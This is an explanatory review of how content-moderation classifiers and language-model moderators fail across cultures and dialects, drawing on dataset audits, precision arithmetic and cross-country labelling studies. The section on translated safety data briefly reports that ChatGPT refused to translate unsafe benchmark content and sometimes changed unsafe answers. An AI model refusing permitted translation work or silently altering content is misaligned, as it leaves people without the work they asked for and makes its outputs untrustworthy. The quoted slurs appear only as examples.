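# Emergent bias in content moderation: how systems built without local social context fail across cultures

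## What emergent bias is, and how posts are moderated automatically

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and acting on them. Software now does most of the finding. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data.

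Emergent bias is systematic unfairness that arises when people use a computer system in a setting, or on a population, that its designers did not account for. In moderation, the missing factor is often local social context: the language variety, norms, history and group conflicts that determine what a post means to the people it reaches. A system built without that context can mark a harmless post as harmful (wrongful flagging, or a false positive) or fail to mark a harmful one (missed harm, or a false negative).

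### Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds of bias

The term "emergent bias" comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased when it discriminates systematically and unfairly. Discrimination is unfair when the system denies people a good or opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A filter that keeps deleting posts because they contain an ordinary word from one group's dialect is biased by this definition, but a glitch that deletes one post at random is not, because it isn't systematic.

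They then sort bias by where it comes from. Preexisting bias exists before the system does, in society or in the people who design it. Technical bias comes from the technology and from trying to make human ideas computable. Examples are a screen too small to show every option and a rough formula that stands in for an ambiguous concept. Emergent bias appears only after the design is finished and people are using the system. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats their example of a flight-ranking program that favours "on-line" flights, meaning journeys that stay with one carrier. The rule causes no systematic unfairness among the national airlines it was built for, but if international airlines are added, the same code puts them at a disadvantage.

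Friedman and Nissenbaum name two ways this can happen. One is that new knowledge emerges in society that the system's design cannot accommodate. Hate speech provides many examples because its vocabulary keeps changing. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who work on harmful-content detection or language tools for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. A professor working on Swahili recalled that during the 2007–08 Kenyan election people spread hatred with the word "madoadoa" (spots). By the 2022 election they had adopted "sipangwi" (I am not told what to do), from a popular song. A classifier trained on the older vocabulary would miss the newer term, and an update that simply blocked the song's title would also flag its fans.

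The other source of emergent bias is a mismatch between the users and the design, in either expertise or values. Written instructions are a mismatch in expertise when the users cannot read. Friedman and Nissenbaum's hypothetical example of a mismatch in values is mathematics software that rewards competition, used by pupils whose culture prizes cooperation. In an example from moderation, a Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that Americans use "dawg" for a friend, while in Kenya the word is disrespectful, and that "fat", an insult in America, can be a compliment in Africa. According to the specialist, Perspective, Google's tool for scoring how toxic a text is, got such cases wrong because it applied an "American scale". This is one practitioner's account and gives no error rate, but it shows how the same mismatch can lead a tool to miss an insult and wrongly flag a compliment.

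### Why the term is hard to apply to a trained classifier

The 1996 scheme predates systems that learn their behaviour from examples, and it fits them awkwardly. Suppose a company trains a classifier mostly on American posts labelled by Americans. The skew was in the data before launch, so strictly it is preexisting bias, or technical bias if it came from how the software processes text. This bias may do little damage on American posts, but it becomes emergent when the company uses the classifier on a population that the data do not represent.

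Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, finds the same problem in Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected potholes during car journeys so that a city could send repair crews. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more potholes. The bias could come from unequal wealth (preexisting), reliance on a feature of certain phones (technical), or a wrong guess about the users (emergent), and Stinson concludes that it is hard to say which.

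Others have stretched the term. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats emergent bias as an almost perfect description of machine learning's risks, because older biases merge inside the trained system and produce new results. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, read it as feedback, in which a system's outputs change the world that supplies its next inputs. Stinson's proposal is more useful for working out what to fix. It separates where in the system a bias sits (choice of problem, data, algorithm, model, use) from who is responsible for it. You can know that the fault lies in the dataset without knowing whether the people who gathered it were careless.

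Bias can also arise when the data are accurate. Stinson describes Toronto-area school boards that filled online classrooms in alphabetical order and then were late hiring teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The names were all correct, so no correction to the data would have prevented the delay.

In moderation, it is most practical to call a bias emergent if the unfairness appears when a system is moved to a new setting, whatever caused the underlying weakness. Skewed data, unsuitable design and too few moderators are then competing or joint explanations for the same failure.

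### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that designers keep moving systems into settings they do not fit partly because of their training. Computer scientists learn to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning practitioners sort problems by type of task, so predicting loan default and predicting reoffending both become "binary classification" and can share a tool. The result is what they call the portability trap, a failure to see that a solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Designers can easily fall into this trap with hate speech detection, because classifying posts as harmful or not looks like the same task in every country.

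Two of their other points are relevant to moderation. The trap can occur even when the subject stays the same, because local concerns about fairness can differ enough between two court districts that a tool built for one does not suit the other. The standard technical remedy, domain adaptation, retunes a model for a new setting but represents context only as a shift in the statistics of inputs and labels. Retuning can account for posts in a new country using different words or containing less hate, but it cannot represent a dispute over what the labels should mean or who gets to assign them.

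Taken strictly, the argument of Selbst and colleagues implies that a system properly designed for fairness cannot be moved to another social context at all. That seems too strong, since a filter for mass-produced spam might still work quite well in a new context. The argument is conceptual and leaves open how much worse a given system would work after a given move.

### From written policy to appeal

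Local context can be lost at every stage of the traditional moderation pipeline. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the streaming company Spotify, describes those stages. Policy specialists write rules and turn them into detailed guidelines, which annotators use to label posts. A model learns from the labels, and the company sets a cut-off for its output. Software and reviewers then enforce the result.

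A policy's definition of harm can leave out local social context. A Kenyan researcher told Shahid and colleagues that ethnic hate speech there often takes the form of superlatives and "us" against "them", and that the researcher's team built its labelling scheme to capture this. Because Twitter left such posts up, the researcher inferred that the company used a different definition. That may be right, but Twitter could also have had the same definition and enforced it weakly.

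Labelling comes next. One industry practitioner in the same interviews said that their company gave Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand. Companies try to send posts to people who know the language, but language-identification software performs poorly on low-resource languages (those with little digital text or labelled training data) and on posts that mix languages. Even well-matched annotators may disagree, because the same word can mean different things in different regions, and the usual training methods reduce their answers to one label. Palla and colleagues add that relabelling old data when guidelines change is often impractical, so labels based on the old guidelines can stay in the training set.

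Before a model learns from text, software splits the text into pieces and often reduces words to their stems. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that the software wrongly shortens a word for nipples, used in sexual harassment, to a stem meaning "sprout", and the model then ignores it. More data would not fix this error because it happens before the data reach the model.

The trained classifier then gives each new post a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers what breaks the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so if the annotators misread a dialect, the classifier learns their misreading. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a commentary from a British society for technology law, objects that a tool with only the post and perhaps some other data from the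 platform will always lack context, and that for many offences guilt depends on facts from outside the platform.

To turn scores into decisions, the company picks a threshold and flags posts that score above it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule, such as the ban on hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. A threshold chosen using posts from one population may work badly for another, even if the model scores posts from both equally well.

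Human reviewers should restore some of the lost context, if they have it themselves. How much review a system needs depends on its threshold. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommends in its *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* proportionally more human review when a company sets an image-matching tool to catch as much as possible, because that setting produces more false alarms. Reviewers' decisions also train Meta's models, so a reviewer who misjudges a post in an unfamiliar dialect adds an error to the next round of training. This is the feedback that Dobbe and colleagues mean.

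Appeals are the last step, and they help only users whose harmless posts were removed. When a harmful post scores below the threshold, there is no decision to contest, so the people it targets have to report it. Meta states that software settles some of these reports without human review.

### Measuring the two errors

Recall and precision measure a classifier's performance at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful posts that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, so the classifier wrongly flags fewer posts but misses more harmful ones. Lowering it usually does the reverse. Selbst and colleagues stress that mathematics cannot determine which error is worse. That depends on each error's local consequences.

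Precision also depends on how common harmful posts are. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall, wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, and is run on 100,000 posts each from India and Kenya. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured the share of hateful posts in random samples of tweets as 1.7% for India and 0.2% for Kenya.

| | India (1.7% hateful) | Kenya (0.2% hateful) |
|---|---|---|
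| Hateful posts | 1,700 | 200 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 1,360 | 160 |
| Hateful posts missed | 340 | 40 |
| Harmless posts | 98,300 | 99,800 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 983 | 998 |
| Precision | 58% | 14% |

Only the setting has changed, and a flag that was right more often than not is now wrong about six times out of seven. In general, if $p$ is the share of harmful posts, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, then

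$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is small, there are so many harmless posts that even a tiny $f$ can produce more false flags than correct ones. To reach 58% precision in Kenya at the same recall, the company would have to cut $f$ from 1% to about 0.12%. Raising the threshold would lower $f$, but it would also lower recall. Pooling the two samples hides the problem, because the combined precision of 43% doesn't match the precision in either country.

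This is only partly emergent bias. The classifier treats individuals alike, since a harmless post has a 1% chance of being flagged in both countries and a hateful post has an 80% chance. But a flag is less likely to be correct in Kenya. If the company deletes flagged posts automatically, 86% of its deletions in Kenya are mistakes, compared with 42% in India. If it sends them to reviewers, the Kenyan team reads about six harmless posts for every hateful one. The example is also optimistic in assuming that the classifier's error rates stay the same in a new country. They are likely to change because the classifier will encounter unfamiliar dialects, slang and conflicts.

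### When the model takes the policy as text

Large language models allow a shorter pipeline. The company puts its written policy and the post into the prompt (the model's input text), and the model returns a judgement. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt. To change the rules, the company edits the policy text instead of labelling a new dataset and retraining. Platforms are already moving this way. For example, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company's newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

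This gives policy writers a way to add local context. If they know that a song title has become a slur, they can add a line about it the same day. The prompt can also include facts about the person posting. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's AI group, shows an example prompt with the account's name, biography, stated country and recent posts. But a country code only indicates which local knowledge might be relevant. Unless the policy spells that knowledge out, it has to come from the model's pretraining text, which includes little in low-resource languages. In the older pipeline, an annotator from the right community could supply knowledge that the policy left out.

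Palla and colleagues argue that thousands of labelled examples smooth over individual misreadings, whereas the prompt that replaces them must convey every nuance by itself. Prompts are also fragile, since replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing capital letters and spacing, can change a model's answers. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that small changes in a policy's wording can alter the decision on an unchanged post. Policies used to take shape in discussion among specialists, moderators and, ideally, community members, and Neumann and colleagues worry that a policy written for a model may be adapted to what the model can apply. They want moderation decisions to stay open to appeal, and they want language models to assist human judgement without replacing it, because a model cannot be held accountable for its decisions.

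Liu and colleagues still turn the model's output into a probability and apply a threshold, which they set on a validation sample to meet targets for precision or recall. The arithmetic of the two countries therefore still applies. The threshold can become harder to use when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning has often reached a conclusion before the model gives a probability, so the scores cluster near 0 and 1. To address this, Liu and colleagues average over several separately generated lines of reasoning.

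Labels are still needed, but fewer of them. In one workflow, policy makers first label a few hundred examples to fix the standard and then train expert reviewers, which takes a couple of months. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, models trained on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained on tens of thousands with ordinary supervised learning. That makes it cheaper to build a classifier for a neglected language, if someone collects a few hundred examples in that language. It also means that a handful of people set the standard, so how well they know a place matters more.

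Small classifiers are also still in use. When OpenAI released its policy-reading model in October 2025, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform the model, and that running the model on all of a platform's content would be slow and expensive. Internally, the company used small, fast classifiers, tuned for high recall, to choose which content the larger model examined. If a platform does the same and its small classifier cannot handle a dialect, harmful posts in that dialect may never reach the larger model.

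## Audits of the data that moderation systems learn from

Companies rarely publish their moderation classifiers, but many of the datasets behind academic classifiers and open language models are public. Researchers can audit these datasets by examining where the text comes from, how people labelled it and what the builders removed. An audit can find a weakness in the data, but whether that weakness leads to wrongful flagging or missed harm depends on training, which few audits examine.

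### Where the posts come from

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, gathered the 75 hate speech datasets they could obtain in eight widely spoken languages. English made up 39% of the datasets and 41% of the labelled posts. Its share of the datasets had fallen from 100% in 2016, as languages such as Arabic caught up. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, found 135 datasets in 36 languages. English was by far the most common, followed by Italian and German, but its share was stable over time. They suggest that different search methods may explain the disagreement.

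Counting languages hides differences between countries that share a language. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets, notes that a dataset's language label often does not establish which country the data represents. Tonneau and colleagues therefore used tweet coordinates and the locations on user profiles to work out where the people posting lived. They compared the results with the number of people in each country who speak each language and the number who use Facebook and Instagram.

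| Language | Over-represented countries | Under-represented countries | Share of posts with a known country |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | US, UK, Canada, Australia | India, Nigeria, Pakistan | 8% |
| Arabic | Jordan; less so Saudi Arabia and Kuwait | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq | 52% |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru | 27% |

The English result is based on a small part of the data, and people in some countries may be more willing to state their location. The causes of the skew differ by language. Jordanian posts dominate the Arabic data because the builders of the largest Arabic dataset deliberately collected them. Most English datasets have no stated country focus, and their mix of countries correlates closely with that of Twitter users (0.99), although large gaps remain for some countries.

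The builders of English datasets also document less. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets report where both the posts and the annotators came from, and those origins at least partly match. None of the English datasets report both. In one widely used English dataset, 48% of the crowdworkers were from Venezuela.

Tonneau and colleagues explain how this could lead classifiers both to miss hate speech and to flag harmless posts. The Fulani, an ethnic group, are a frequent target of online hatred in Nigeria but not in the US or UK. American and British posts contain few insults aimed at them, so a classifier trained on those posts gives such insults low scores and misses them. A classifier can also wrongly flag a post when a word's meaning differs between countries. "Paki" is a slur in Britain and a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan. If most of the training posts containing it are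 British, the classifier learns to treat the word as strong evidence of hate and may flag a Pakistani user's post about the national cricket team. These predictions are plausible, but the audit did not measure error rates by country.

The way researchers search for posts can make the skew worse. Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets and found that the builders of 73 had searched for keywords. Builders who do not know a local slur will not search for it, so posts that use it are unlikely to enter the dataset. Tonneau and colleagues found in *HateDay* that the groups most often targeted in academic datasets differ from those most often targeted in real posts, and these gaps in keyword searches may be one reason. Some widely spoken languages also have little training data. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) used public datasets in 14 languages, and those for Hindi, Malay, Korean, Chinese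 and Persian each had fewer than about 4,500 hateful examples.

### How annotators labelled African American English

The best-known audits of labels date from 2019 and concern African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained one simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by two groups of American users, whose language resembled that of either Black or white neighbourhoods. The classifier trained on a dataset that Davidson had co-created in 2017 marked 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. The five classifiers had eleven categories of abuse or spam in total, and they assigned nine of these at a higher rate to the Black-aligned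 tweets.

Nobody checked whether the flagged tweets were harmful, so these rates show how often tweets were flagged, not how often they were flagged wrongly. The groups might also have used certain swear words at different rates, so Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the same 2017 dataset and compared its results on held-out tweets with the annotators' labels. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. It passed 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled hateful or offensive, but only 1.1% of such tweets in African American English.

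Later papers, such as *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), repeat the 46% figure, but it does not represent ordinary posts well. The dataset's builders had searched for terms from a lexicon of hate speech, and annotators labelled 83% of the results hateful or offensive. When Sap and colleagues ran the classifier on a general collection of tweets, the average probability it gave to "offensive" was still much higher for African American English (38.7%) than for white-aligned English (18.5%).

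The skew could have entered in three steps. First, the keyword search collected tweets containing words that are slurs when outsiders use them but are often friendly within the community. Annotators then saw the text without its author or audience and labelled many of these tweets offensive. Finally, the classifier learned to associate the label with everything else common in those tweets, including harmless grammar and vocabulary. For a simple classifier that counts words, the effect of seeing a word $w$ is

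$$\frac{P(\text{offensive}\mid w)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid w)}=\frac{P(w\mid \text{offensive})}{P(w\mid \text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{offensive})}{P(\text{harmless})}.$$

Suppose "finna" (going to) appears in 6% of the tweets labelled offensive and 1% of those labelled harmless. The word then multiplies the odds that a post is classed as offensive by six. If a post would otherwise have a 10% chance, its odds rise from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, which is a 40% chance. A classifier with a 30% threshold would flag the post because of a word that no annotator objected to. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* adds that models may learn and amplify such correlations even from perfect labels. That could happen if the keyword search mostly collected the dialect's angrier posts.

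Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label tweets differently if they knew the dialect. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different crowdworkers in each. The first group saw only the text. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the first group's answers to whether the tweet could offend anyone were "yes", compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third.

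The experiment shows that some of the labels depended on missing context, but not that the lower figures are correct. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no benchmark from speakers of the dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that telling annotators about dialect can also feed their biases. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' beliefs affect their ratings too. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 78 do not report who the annotators were, so users cannot check for this. In 48 datasets, a majority vote settles disagreements, which discards the correct reading if two annotators out of three misread a dialect.

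Researchers have found similar biases in newer kinds of model than the classifiers of 2019, which are now obsolete. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard English. The number of posts a platform would wrongly flag depends on its threshold, so it cannot be inferred from this ratio. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that they were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight language models favoured standard English when continuing a text, even one that had begun in the dialect. This preference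 was strongest for double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The last two studies did not measure moderation errors, but their results suggest that better architectures have not removed the underlying problem.

### What filters remove before training

A language model used as a moderator has also learned from pretraining on a huge collection of mostly web text, which developers filter first. A blocklist removes any page that contains a banned word. A toxicity filter removes text that a classifier scores as harmful, and a "quality" filter typically removes pages that differ too much from a reference collection such as Wikipedia.

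C4, a web corpus that Google built for its T5 model, exists in versions with and without blocklist filtering. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the blocklist disproportionately removed African American English, and *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this. The 2025 paper's counts imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that software had identified as African American English. The list also changed which features of the dialect were common in the remaining text. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards.

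Deas and colleagues audited 12 corpora. In all but one, which keeps only educational text, African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. Of the 16 automated filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove text in African American English than text in white mainstream English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing.

The software used to identify the dialect in these results often misidentified it. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents it had picked out and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Among the documents with the highest confidence scores, the share was only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter test used documents with high confidence scores, so some of what the filters rejected may have been junk.

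Native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to have come from a native speaker. These texts included marketing posts by companies imitating the dialect. A model trained on C4 is therefore exposed to little African American English, and some of that is imitation.

The choice of filter affects which groups lose more text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages and counted mentions of people by gender and origin. The blocklist used for C4 removed 4.2% of the sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men. It removed fewer of the sentences mentioning people from postcolonial countries or minorities, 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. By contrast, a quality filter based on Wikipedia removed more sentences about men than about women. The study did not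 examine who wrote the texts.

If a blocklist removes every page containing a reclaimed slur, the model loses the friendly uses along with the hateful ones. It may then treat the word as an insult wherever it appears and wrongly flag friendly posts. Filtering can also make abuse harder to recognise. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at classifying toxicity. None of the audits in this section traces a particular moderation mistake to a particular filter, and doing so is becoming harder. Of the 55 model reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed, most of the recent ones do not release their filtering code or its results, and several do not mention harm filters.

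### Safety data translated from English

Guard models are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. Their developers need examples in many languages, and machine translation is the cheapest way to get them. Mustafa and Wu (2026) report in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that 77% of the 1.91 million training examples for PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, are machine translations of English data. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages, and Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) write in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that its multilingual data also relies substantially on translation.

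Safety data translated from English keep their original labels and can't include harms that nobody expressed in English. For example, English safety data contain no equivalent of the Kenyan ethnic insult "madoadoa" (spots). They might contain a harmless sentence about a leopard's spots, and its Swahili translation would be labeled "safe". Adding more translated data of this kind would teach the model that the word is harmless.

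The categories of harm come from English as well. Mustafa and Wu describe IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark that identifies seven local categories, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state philosophy. None appears in either of two widely used Western lists of harms. Some developers adapt their examples before translating them. For instance, the CultureGuard dataset replaces American social security numbers with Aadhaar, India's identity numbers. This makes an example about identity theft more realistic in India, but the list of harms stays the same.

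Translation can also go wrong. SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test, reports that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes changed unsafe answers. Its developers switched to another translator but still dropped the "Sensitive Topics" category because the Chinese and English answers differed systematically on political questions. *LinguaSafe* (2025), a benchmark in 12 languages, cites evidence that models produce less toxic output in response to translated prompts than to text originally written in the language. Its developers combined machine translation with rewriting by language models and correction by people, which cut the error rate for Bengali from 71% to 12%.

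Still, translation is better than nothing. Mustafa and Wu report that CultureGuard improved on safety models trained only on English by 31%. Threats and requests for bomb-making instructions probably translate well enough. Having native speakers label posts in their own languages also takes a lot of work. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 posts in 15 African languages labeled by native speakers, required more than 20 institutions, and it has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech for some of the languages.

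### What the test data leave out

Developers use benchmarks to decide which model to release and where to set its threshold, so a gap in the test data can leave a weakness undetected. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine features. Of the safety benchmarks, 18 scored zero for coverage of dialects and code-switching (mixing languages), meaning they tested only the standard written language. Only three made such variation central, and two of those were built for Singapore. Just seven of the 27 focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten benchmarks of general ability.

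Only five of the safety benchmarks systematically measured how often a system rejects harmless content, and seven did not assess it at all. Those seven include AfriHate, the Arabic benchmark AraSafe and BengaliMoralBench, all of which contain material by native speakers and so are among the best suited to revealing when systems wrongly flag local speech.

Suppose model A wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in the standard language and 40% in a dialect, while model B wrongly flags 5% of both. On a benchmark with no dialect posts, A looks better because its error rate is 2% and B's is 5%. Adding some dialect posts may not change the choice if the developer looks only at the overall rate. When 5% of the harmless test posts are in dialect, A's overall rate is 3.9%, which is still lower than B's.

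Scores from 0 to 2 leave room for judgement. When Wu independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, Wu and Mustafa gave the same score only 51% of the time, although 92% of their scores were within one point of each other. Agreement was among the lowest for dialect and code-switching. They then tightened the definitions and rescored all the benchmarks, but did not repeat the reliability check. The finding that most benchmarks neglect dialect is probably sound, but the exact count of 18 is less certain. The review also cannot show that better benchmarks lead to better moderation, as Mustafa and Wu acknowledge. Only one of the 27 benchmarks reported validation in a production setting.

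### Whether more data would be enough

Sabadin and colleagues argue that more data for neglected communities is not enough, because the best-documented dialect penalty occurs within English, which has more data than any other language. They conclude that the problem also lies in "what the data is asked to teach".

English as a whole is well resourced, but African American English makes up less than 0.2% of the documents in every corpus that Deas and colleagues audited. Bias against the dialect could therefore be another result of scarce data, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems that more data would not help.

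That reply works better for pretraining than for labels. As a flexible classifier receives more labelled examples, its output for a post $x$ approaches $P(y=1\mid x)$, where $y=1$ means that an annotator marks the post as harmful. With more data, the classifier estimates the annotators' behaviour more precisely, but the data don't correct that behaviour. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, collecting ten times as many judgements from people who saw only the text would make the 42.5% figure more precise, but would not move it towards the 33.1% given by people who knew which dialect it was in.

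Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on about 100,000 tweets, four times as many as in the 2017 dataset. It wrongly marked 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. Both rates are lower than with the smaller dataset, but the ratio between them is slightly higher, at 5.8 instead of 5.1. The datasets also differ in their labels and in how their builders collected the tweets, so the comparison only suggests that a larger dataset does not reduce the relative disparity.

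Careful labelling can sometimes make up for a lack of data. Mustafa and Wu cite a shared task in which teams competed to build classifiers for the same data in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. The best system for Bodo, the language with the fewest resources, scored 0.85 on F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall), while the best for English scored 0.81. Annotators agreed much more often on the Bodo posts. Those posts were also easier to classify, so the result does not show that a small dataset is as good as a large one.

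The value of more data therefore depends on the error. If a classifier was trained without examples of "madoadoa" as an ethnic insult, local posts can supply them. A classifier that flags friendly speech in a dialect needs examples marked as harmless by people who understand the dialect, and adding more posts labeled the old way would only reinforce the mistake.

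## Experiments and surveys in which people from different countries judge the same posts

Most moderation classifiers learn a single label for each training post, either harmful or harmless. When people in different countries disagree about a label because some of them lack relevant knowledge, a company can fix the problem by choosing better-informed annotators. But if they disagree because their norms differ, no single label is right everywhere, and a classifier that works perfectly in one country will make errors in another. Researchers have studied why people disagree by showing the same posts to people in several countries.

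### CREHate: five countries label the same English posts

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, ran the most direct test. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 English posts, 980 of them from an existing collection that mostly reflects North America. The other 600 came from Reddit and from comments on news channels' YouTube videos, 150 each for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. To find these 600 posts, they asked people in each country which groups are common targets and which words people use against them. They then recruited 1,061 annotators from the four countries and the United States, and gave them all the United Nations definition of hate speech, with examples. Five people from each country marked each post as hate or not, and the majority judgment became that country's label.

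All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Four of the five agreed on another 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split the countries three to two. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of the posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

These figures limit what a single set of labels can achieve. Suppose a company gives each post the label that most of the five countries chose. That label matches five countries, four or three, so the average match is

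$$0.562\times 1+0.255\times 0.8+0.183\times 0.6=0.876.$$

A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would contradict a country's own majority on about 12% of the posts. One that perfectly reproduced Singapore's labels would differ from South Africa's on 26% of them. The figures would be much lower for ordinary posts, most of which everyone considers harmless. Lee and colleagues chose contentious posts, and local annotators had marked 40–48% of the 600 local posts as hateful in a first check.

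One of the Australian posts complains about "special treatment" for Aboriginal people and calls them "abbos", a slur. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled it hate, but majorities in Singapore and the United States did not. A majority meant at least three of a country's five annotators, so between 9 and 19 of the 25 annotators considered the post hateful, and a pooled vote could have gone either way. A company with only American annotators would have labelled it as not hateful. A classifier trained on enough labels like that would miss the slur in Australia, where it does the most damage.

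The Americans may not have known the word, or they may have known it and read the post as a political opinion. Someone could have explained the word to them, but if they disagreed about what counts as hate, more information might not have changed their minds. A missing fact seems a more likely explanation for the disagreement over a joke from the North American collection about planting trees in Harlem for "free public transit". The joke likens Black people to monkeys, but readers have to know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood to see this. South Africa was the only country whose majority did not label it hate.

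Lee and colleagues tried to explain such splits. Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, above all sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong personal views on a divisive topic. They inferred these reasons from the posts without asking the annotators. Their own first judgements agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

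### How much of the disagreement comes from nationality

Any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts, even if everyone comes from the same town. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from the 25 judgements of each post, regardless of nationality, and compared the groups' majority labels. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Average agreement between pairs of countries was about 2.6 standard deviations lower. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was 8.4 standard deviations below the random average, while agreement between Australia and Britain was 3.2 above it.

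Those gaps are too large to be plausibly explained by chance, but they are smaller than they sound in standard deviations. Random groups disagreed with each other on 19% of posts, and groups sorted by country disagreed on 21%. Sorting people by nationality therefore added about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and seven for the two countries that differed most. These figures somewhat understate the effect of nationality because the random groups also contained people from different countries.

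Recruitment may account for some of the gap too. Lee and colleagues found their Singaporean annotators through one crowdwork platform, their American ones through another and the rest through a third. Singapore is in both of the pairs that agreed least, and its platform may attract different people. But countries agreed less about the local posts (76%) than about the mostly North American ones (80%), as one would expect if local knowledge matters.

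Lee and colleagues also asked five language models to classify the posts. GPT-4, the most accurate, matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Singaporeans agreed with each other less often than Americans did, which would lower any model's score, so the researchers also looked only at posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed. The gap remained, with GPT-4 matching 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. Adding "in Singapore" to the question slightly lowered GPT-4's match with the Singaporean labels, to 73.3%, but this gave the model only the country's name and no information about local slurs or politics. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and are obsolete, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

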